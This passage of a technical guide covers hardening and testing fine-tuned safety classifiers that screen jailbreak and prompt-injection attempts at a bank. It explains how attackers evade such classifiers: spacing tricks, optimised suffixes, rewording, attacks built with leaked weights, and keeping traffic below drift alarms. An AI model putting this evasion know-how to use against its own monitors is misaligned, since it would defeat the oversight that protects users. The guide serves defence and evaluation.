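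The distance doesn't depend on the classifier's score, so this process can find attacks that the classifier passed. But a single optimised input won't form a group of 30. Sangfor still relies on its security staff, customers' reports and published research to discover new jailbreak techniques.

With this process, Sangfor dealt with a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months it closed 14 of 15 new gaps without engineers having to take over. "Closed" means that the new version passed Sangfor's own tests.

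*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) trains a separate model for each new threat instead of retraining the whole classifier. It freezes the existing models and updates only a router that assigns each input to a model. The older models therefore keep what they learned, but the router is another component that an attacker could try to mislead.

### Why the gain is uneven

Training on attacks lowers the loss on rewrites found by the search or taken from the traffic, but it does not ensure that the classifier does equally well on others. The classifier may learn what the attacks have in common or only how those examples were disguised. Peng and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with a 240-fold reduction on familiar attacks and a 15-fold reduction on varied ones. Another of their defences, which used a language model to write text-matching rules from the same examples, did nearly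 as well on the familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect on the varied ones.

Some kinds of attack also remain harder than others after training. On AdvBench, the modified Llama Guard 3 correctly classified every text with an optimised ending, but only 66% and 73% of those altered by the two methods that rewrote whole sentences. Rewriting can remove the phrases that the classifier relies on, whereas adding tokens leaves the original request visible. The strength of the attack also matters. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, a Granite Guardian model that IBM had trained partly on optimised attacks resisted attacks that added one token far better than those that added four.

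*DARWIN* tested how far the protection extends by keeping whole families of attack that worked by different mechanisms out of training. An early version of the classifier missed 54% of these attacks and a late version missed 26%. When training used a small, fixed set of attack methods, the late version missed 49%. Varied training attacks helped the classifier catch unfamiliar ones, but it still missed about a quarter of them, even though nobody had adapted them to the classifier.

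False positives can rise because a disguise is an easy thing to recognise. If every oddly written training example is harmful, the classifier can lower its loss by flagging odd writing. The *DARWIN* researchers tested this by removing the harmless examples in two steps:

| Harmless training examples | Everyday practical questions flagged | Harmless questions on sensitive topics flagged |
|---|---|---|
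| Plain and disguised | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| Plain only | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| None | 41.8% | 75.0% |

Removing them also increased recall on harmful prompts, so an operator who looked only at recall would have chosen a worse classifier. The paper suggests that recall rose because the classifier flagged prompts indiscriminately, not because it got better at detecting intent. Even the best version flagged one in five harmless questions on sensitive topics, which could matter to a bank whose customers often ask about fraud.

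The harmless training examples must resemble the harmful ones. When Sangfor adds a harmful topic such as gambling, Ming and colleagues make all the new harmless examples about the same topic, for instance requests for material that discourages gambling, because the classifier could otherwise learn to block the whole topic. When they add a new disguise, they apply it to ordinary safe requests too, and make 20% to 30% of the harmless examples closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

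Each retrained classifier is a new target, so results against old attacks don't show how it will withstand new ones. Peng, Lv, Ming and their colleagues all report static tests. *DARWIN* includes a stronger test, in which the researchers saved the attacker and the classifier at seven stages and ran every attacker against every classifier, with up to 60 queries per request. Later classifiers resisted earlier attackers better, but attackers also became more successful against earlier classifiers, with one that had 150 methods beating the classifier from the 50-method stage 84% of the time. The paper concludes that newly developed attacks keep exposing weaknesses and that training has to continue.

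This test still used only the attacker that had helped train the classifier. The same paper shows why testing with an outside attacker matters. Its own attack methods succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests against four language models that other researchers had hardened in similar loops.

Repeatedly attacking a model during training can still make it more robust. *SecPO* reran an optimised attack on successive versions of a language model trained with its main method, and after 30 training steps the attack rarely found an injection that worked. This is better evidence of robustness than results on a fixed test set, though a stronger attack might still have found working injections.

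### Cleaning up the input

For some attacks, an operator can do better with input normalisation, which converts different versions of the same text into one standard form before the classifier scores it. For example, it can remove spaces inserted in the middle of words.

Inserting spaces inside words works because the tokenizer splits a broken word into fragments that the classifier has rarely seen together. A ten-letter word has nine gaps between its letters, and each can contain a space or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 versions. A phrase of three such words has about 134 million. Adversarial training can include only a tiny fraction of these, so it relies on the classifier generalising to the rest.

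Normalisation covers them all. Let N be the cleaning step, and suppose it turns the altered text x′ and the original x into the same string. Then

s(N(x′)) = s(N(x)),

whatever the classifier's weights are. The attacker gains nothing from the alteration even with white-box access, and later fine-tuning can't make the classifier forget the defence. Harmless messages with the same odd spacing also get the scores they would have had without it, so this method doesn't teach the classifier to distrust unusual formatting.

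Meta built a defence of this kind into Prompt Guard 2 by modifying its tokenizer to resist inserted spaces and fragmented tokens, which are words split into smaller pieces than usual. The model card gives no separate results for this change, so the argument for it rests on how it works, and an operator would have to measure how many alterations it undoes.

Normalisation only reverses the alterations it was built to reverse. A spelling corrector might undo many typos, but it can't help with a request in indirect language, which contains no errors to correct. The classifier still needs training on reworded attacks, and cleaning the text first lets more of the training examples cover them.

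If the cleaning step deletes text that the language model can still read, an attacker can hide a request from the classifier in that text. The bank could prevent this by sending the cleaned text to the language model as well, but that might damage account references, tables or code in which spacing matters.

A bank that fine-tunes Prompt Guard 2 keeps Meta's protection against attacks that alter spacing only if it uses the modified tokenizer in both training and deployment. Loading the base model's standard tokenizer would make the fine-tuned model vulnerable to these attacks again, and a test on normally written messages wouldn't reveal the mistake.

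## How to test whether a fine-tuned copy is more robust

A bank has to attack both its fine-tuned copy and the public classifier to find out whether the copy is harder to evade. This comparison alone won't explain a difference between them, because the copy has new weights, a new threshold and perhaps attacks in its training data. The bank can separate these causes by testing two more copies.

### Four classifiers and four kinds of attack

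The bank trains three copies of the public classifier with the same settings. It trains the traffic copy on the bank's own messages. It trains the recipe copy on the same number of messages from an unrelated application, such as a cooking site, with the same proportions of acceptable and unacceptable examples. It trains the attack-trained copy on the bank's messages plus attacks built to fool the classifier.

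The recipe copy shows how much robustness comes from changing the weights alone. Its training data contain nothing about banking, so if it resists an attack as well as the traffic copy does, the bank's messages probably didn't cause the resistance. The choice of unrelated data may matter, because *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports that attack success against fine-tuned language models varied with the training dataset and rose after training on legal or cybersecurity text. A bank that can afford it should therefore train two copies on different subjects unrelated to banking.

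Each classifier is then tested against static attacks, attacks built on the public weights, attacks built by querying that classifier, and attacks built with its own weights. The evasion rates below are invented to show how to read the results. They assume 300 unacceptable requests per cell and a threshold for each classifier that gives a 1% false positive rate on the bank's traffic.

| Classifier | Static attacks | Built on the public weights | Built by query | Built with its own weights |
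|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public classifier | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Recipe copy | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Traffic copy | 12% | 40% | 62% | 88% |
| Attack-trained copy | 8% | 25% | 40% | 70% |

The static attacks measure how well each classifier does against attackers who don't adapt. Evasion falls from 20% to 12% for the traffic copy but doesn't change for the recipe copy, so the bank's messages caused the drop. This is probably because the traffic copy gives ordinary banking messages lower scores and can therefore use a lower threshold. The bank can check this by testing the traffic copy on the same attacks at the old threshold. If evasion returns to 20%, the gain came from lowering the threshold.

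The traffic copy is still easy to fool when the attacker has its weights, with evasion at 88%. With attacks built on the public weights, evasion falls from 90% to 40% for the traffic copy, but it also falls to 50% for the recipe copy, so different weights alone could account for 40 of the 50 points. The fall to 40% shows only that the attacker didn't have the traffic copy's weights.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) contains an example of this effect. The researchers optimised an attack against a detector that reads a language model's internal activity, and the detector's recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 100% to 48%. The same attack lowered the recall of a separate text classifier only from 62.5% to 60%. That small drop is weak evidence that the text classifier is robust, because it was the weaker detector before the attack and nobody had optimised an attack against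 it.

The query attacks estimate what a persistent outsider could achieve. They should start from the inputs built on the public weights, since a real attacker has those weights too, and use only the feedback the application gives its users. The public classifier has the same rate in three cells because anyone who attacks it already has its weights.

Attacks built with a classifier's own weights measure the robustness that would remain after a leak. In the table, only the attack-trained copy has gained much, with evasion down from 88% to 70%. These attacks also help check the test. Someone with the weights can do everything an outsider can, so the evasion rate for these attacks should be at least as high as the others in the same row. If it is lower, the search was too weak, and the bank should strengthen it before drawing any conclusion.

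### Keeping the comparison fair

The bank sets each threshold on messages that none of the copies trained on. Otherwise a copy can seem more robust because it flags more of everything. *Regime-Conditional Verification* reports that fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 raised recall by an average of 6.3 percentage points, but in four of five training runs the false positive rate also exceeded the limit the researchers had set beforehand.

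Using the same numerical threshold for every copy doesn't solve this. *PIDS-Bench* trained a DeBERTa detector five times and chose the threshold for each run that gave the best results on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

Matching the false positive rates takes many ordinary messages. If a classifier flags 10 of 1,000 acceptable messages, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 flags in 10,000 messages, the range narrows to 0.8–1.2%. The bank should choose the thresholds on one part of its held-out traffic and confirm the rates on another. It should also apply every alteration used in the attacks to some acceptable messages, as Bassani and Sanchez did with their safe control set.

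Attack budgets must be equal as well. Each classifier should face the same starting requests, with the same limits on queries, gradient steps and added text. Any human testers should spend as long on the copy as on the public classifier. Recording the evasion rate at several points during the attack also helps. If the copy's rate is 30% after 100 queries and 85% after 10,000, its advantage is that it takes more queries to evade, which is useful only if the bank notices or limits large numbers of queries.

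An input should count as a successful attack only if it gets past the classifier and still works on the language model. Suppose 60 of 300 inputs pass the public classifier and 36 pass the copy, so the evasion rate falls from 20% to 12%. If 30 of the 60 and 28 of the 36 also work on the language model, the rate of successful attacks falls only from 10% to 9.3%. Nearly all the extra inputs the copy catches would have failed on the language model anyway. Recording both rates shows whether the copy catches more inputs and whether it prevents more successful attacks.

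The bank has to decide what counts as a successful attack before it starts testing. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests agents that browse the web, defines success in advance for each injection and resets the test environment to the same state before every attempt, so a file or message left over from one attempt can't affect the next.

A language model may also do what the attacker wanted without being attacked. In *Confidently Wrong*, some injections told the model to use emoji, and an emoji in the output counted as success. Models sometimes add emoji unprompted, so the study also ran the same documents without the injections and subtracted the rate at which emoji appeared. Automatic checks like this are convenient when the attack leaves an obvious sign. For harmful answers in ordinary prose, people should check a sample, because automatic judges make many mistakes on difficult cases.

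Finally, the bank should train on older messages and test on newer ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A random split would have hidden most of that decline, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 templates, and the same templates would have appeared in both the training and test sets.

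### How many attacks the test needs

Suppose the evasion rate is p₁ for the public classifier and p₂ for the copy, and the bank tests each on n separate attacks. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

If 300 attacks succeed 20% of the time against the original classifier and 12% of the time against the fine-tuned copy, the difference is 8 points, plus or minus 5.8. The copy is probably more robust, but the true improvement could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points. With 100 attacks and the same success rates, the margin is 10 points. The true change could then be anywhere from a deterioration of 2 points to an improvement of 18, so the result doesn't show that the copy is better.

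Even a test with 300 attacks can miss a real improvement. If the true rates are 20% and 12%, it will find a clear difference about 77% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for a test with 100 attacks.

The bank can get a more precise comparison from the same number of attacks by starting with the same requests for both classifiers and comparing the results for each request. Suppose 60 of 300 requests evade the public classifier and 36 evade the copy, with 30 evading both. Then 30 evade only the public classifier and 6 evade only the copy. The other 264 have the same outcome on both, and the margin of error falls to 3.8 points.

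These margins don't account for chance differences between training runs. Fraser and colleagues found a 9-point spread between random seeds, which is larger than the improvement in this example, so the bank should train each copy several times and report the spread. The researchers also got different results when they repeated the same test on the same model, because a language model can give a different answer each time. This variation was generally larger for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When the bank checks whether an attack works, it should either remove the randomness from the language model's answers or try each input more than once.

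With so many cells, some differences will look convincing by chance. If the bank makes six independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. The bank should therefore choose its main comparison beforehand. To judge whether training on its own traffic makes the classifier inherently harder to evade, the main comparison should be between the traffic copy and the recipe copy, with the attacker holding the weights of each.

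### What researchers have measured so far

A search of preprints found no study that measures how well adaptive attacks evade a safety classifier before and after fine-tuning on an operator's own traffic. Companies may have run such tests privately. The closest published studies each leave out part of this comparison.

Piet and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of fine-tuning on one's own traffic. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a general-purpose language model, to detect jailbreaks using the first month of their data. Every week they used the current detector to label the new messages, then retrained it on everything collected so far. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the one trained only on the first month.

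When the researchers started with a month of data, correct human labels did no better than the detector's own, because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector's labels to stay accurate. When they started with only one week, recall at a 0.3% false positive rate was 97.3% with the detector's own labels and 99.8% with human ones.

These were static tests. People had written the jailbreaks, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. They also tried two kinds of automatically optimised jailbreak that were not in the training data. Of those that drew a harmful answer from a language model, the retrained detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. They give no figures for the original detector on these attacks, so we can't tell whether retraining helped. They also ran Prompt Guard on their main dataset, where it caught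 86.9% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, but they don't report retraining it.

*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests six attack methods on ten pairs of text classifiers from Hugging Face, each pair consisting of a public model and a version fine-tuned from it. Three of the pairs shared the same original model. The attack success rate was on average 12.6 percentage points higher after fine-tuning. It rose in all eight pairs based on BERT and fell in both pairs based on Electra. Most of the samples that fooled a public model also fooled its fine-tuned version, but the paper gives the share as 71.3% in its introduction and 78.57% in its results.

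This study suggests that fine-tuning can make a text classifier easier to evade, but it is weak evidence about the bank's copy. Many of the models classified sentiment, and the researchers didn't match false positive rates. They attacked every model with English film and product reviews, although one pair of models was meant for Japanese, so some of the apparent successes may have happened because the models were unsuited to the text.

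*PromptSleuth* (2025) shows how one missing test can make a result hard to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, which had missed 177 attacks in their dataset. The fine-tuned version missed none and raised no false alarms. When they changed the content of the attacks but kept the structure, the fine-tuned version missed 85 of 100. They take this as a sign of overfitting, which is plausible, but they didn't run the public version on the changed attacks, and it might have missed even more.

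*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) finds that a detector fine-tuned on attacks missed far more under an adaptive attack than its untuned base model did.

### Monitoring and retesting

After deployment, the bank can track the false positive rate by reviewing only the messages that its copy flags. With 10,000 acceptable messages a day and a target of 1%, it should see about 100 false alarms a day. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and counts one as damaged if an update to the language model at least doubles or at least halves its false positive rate. The bank could borrow this rule and investigate if false alarms rise to 200 a day or fall to 50. A sudden fall is worth investigating because it can mean that the scores of attacks have dropped too.

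Missed attacks are much harder to find. If one message in 1,000 is an attack and the copy misses 20% of them, about 2 in 10,000 messages are missed attacks. Someone who reads 300 random unflagged messages has roughly a 6% chance of seeing one. Reading the messages just below the threshold may not help. In *Confidently Wrong*, the attacks that public detectors missed had average scores of 0.01 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1, in every dataset.

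Another option is to compare recent scores with those from a reference period. If F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, a common measure of the change is

D = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that sounds when D exceeds a set limit. It detected 86.8% of the changes without sounding on matching traffic that hadn't changed. Detection took about 40 messages on average with a window of 100 scores. These changes were easy to spot because the stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. On varied everyday traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless the limit was recalibrated on similar traffic. The paper is a single-author preprint with 19 listed corrections to its previous version, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

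*Regime-Conditional Verification* tested a more gradual change, in which attacks made up a growing share of the traffic. Its alarm, which estimates how often the classifier is wrong from the classifier's internal activity, sounded in all 100 runs, when attacks had reached a median of 11.5% of incoming messages. An alarm based on the distribution of scores also sounded in every run, at a median of 13.4%. Either alarm could reveal a large campaign against the bank, but one careful attacker would never send enough messages to set off either one.

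A second classifier can catch some of these individual attacks. In Leong's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 37 of 49 optimised inputs that had evaded a smaller classifier. When the attacker had the weights of two related classifiers and optimised against them, 11 of 20 prompts scored below 0.5 on both. The second classifier is therefore most useful when attackers don't know about it. The bank could also log the public classifier's score for each message. If the copy flags a message that the public classifier scores unusually low, the sender may have practised on the public weights.

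The bank should repeat the full test whenever it retrains its copy, changes the classifier's input format or learns that the weights or training data have leaked. It should also retest when it updates or replaces the language model, because inputs that had no effect on the old model may work on the new one. If the classifier reads the language model's internal activity, the change can also make its verdicts unreliable. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated such updates and found that, under the largest change, verdicts given with 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time.

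Static tests are easy enough to run on a schedule. A detector retrained monthly did as well as one retrained weekly on the last month of Piet and colleagues' data, so a monthly check is a reasonable starting point. With a small test set, though, an update can pass or fail by chance. *Regime-Conditional Verification* accepted an update if recall on 300 labelled examples had fallen by no more than 5 points, but the standard error of each recall measurement was 3 to 7 points.

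The adaptive tests need new attacks each time, because inputs built against the previous copy are only transfer attacks on its replacement.
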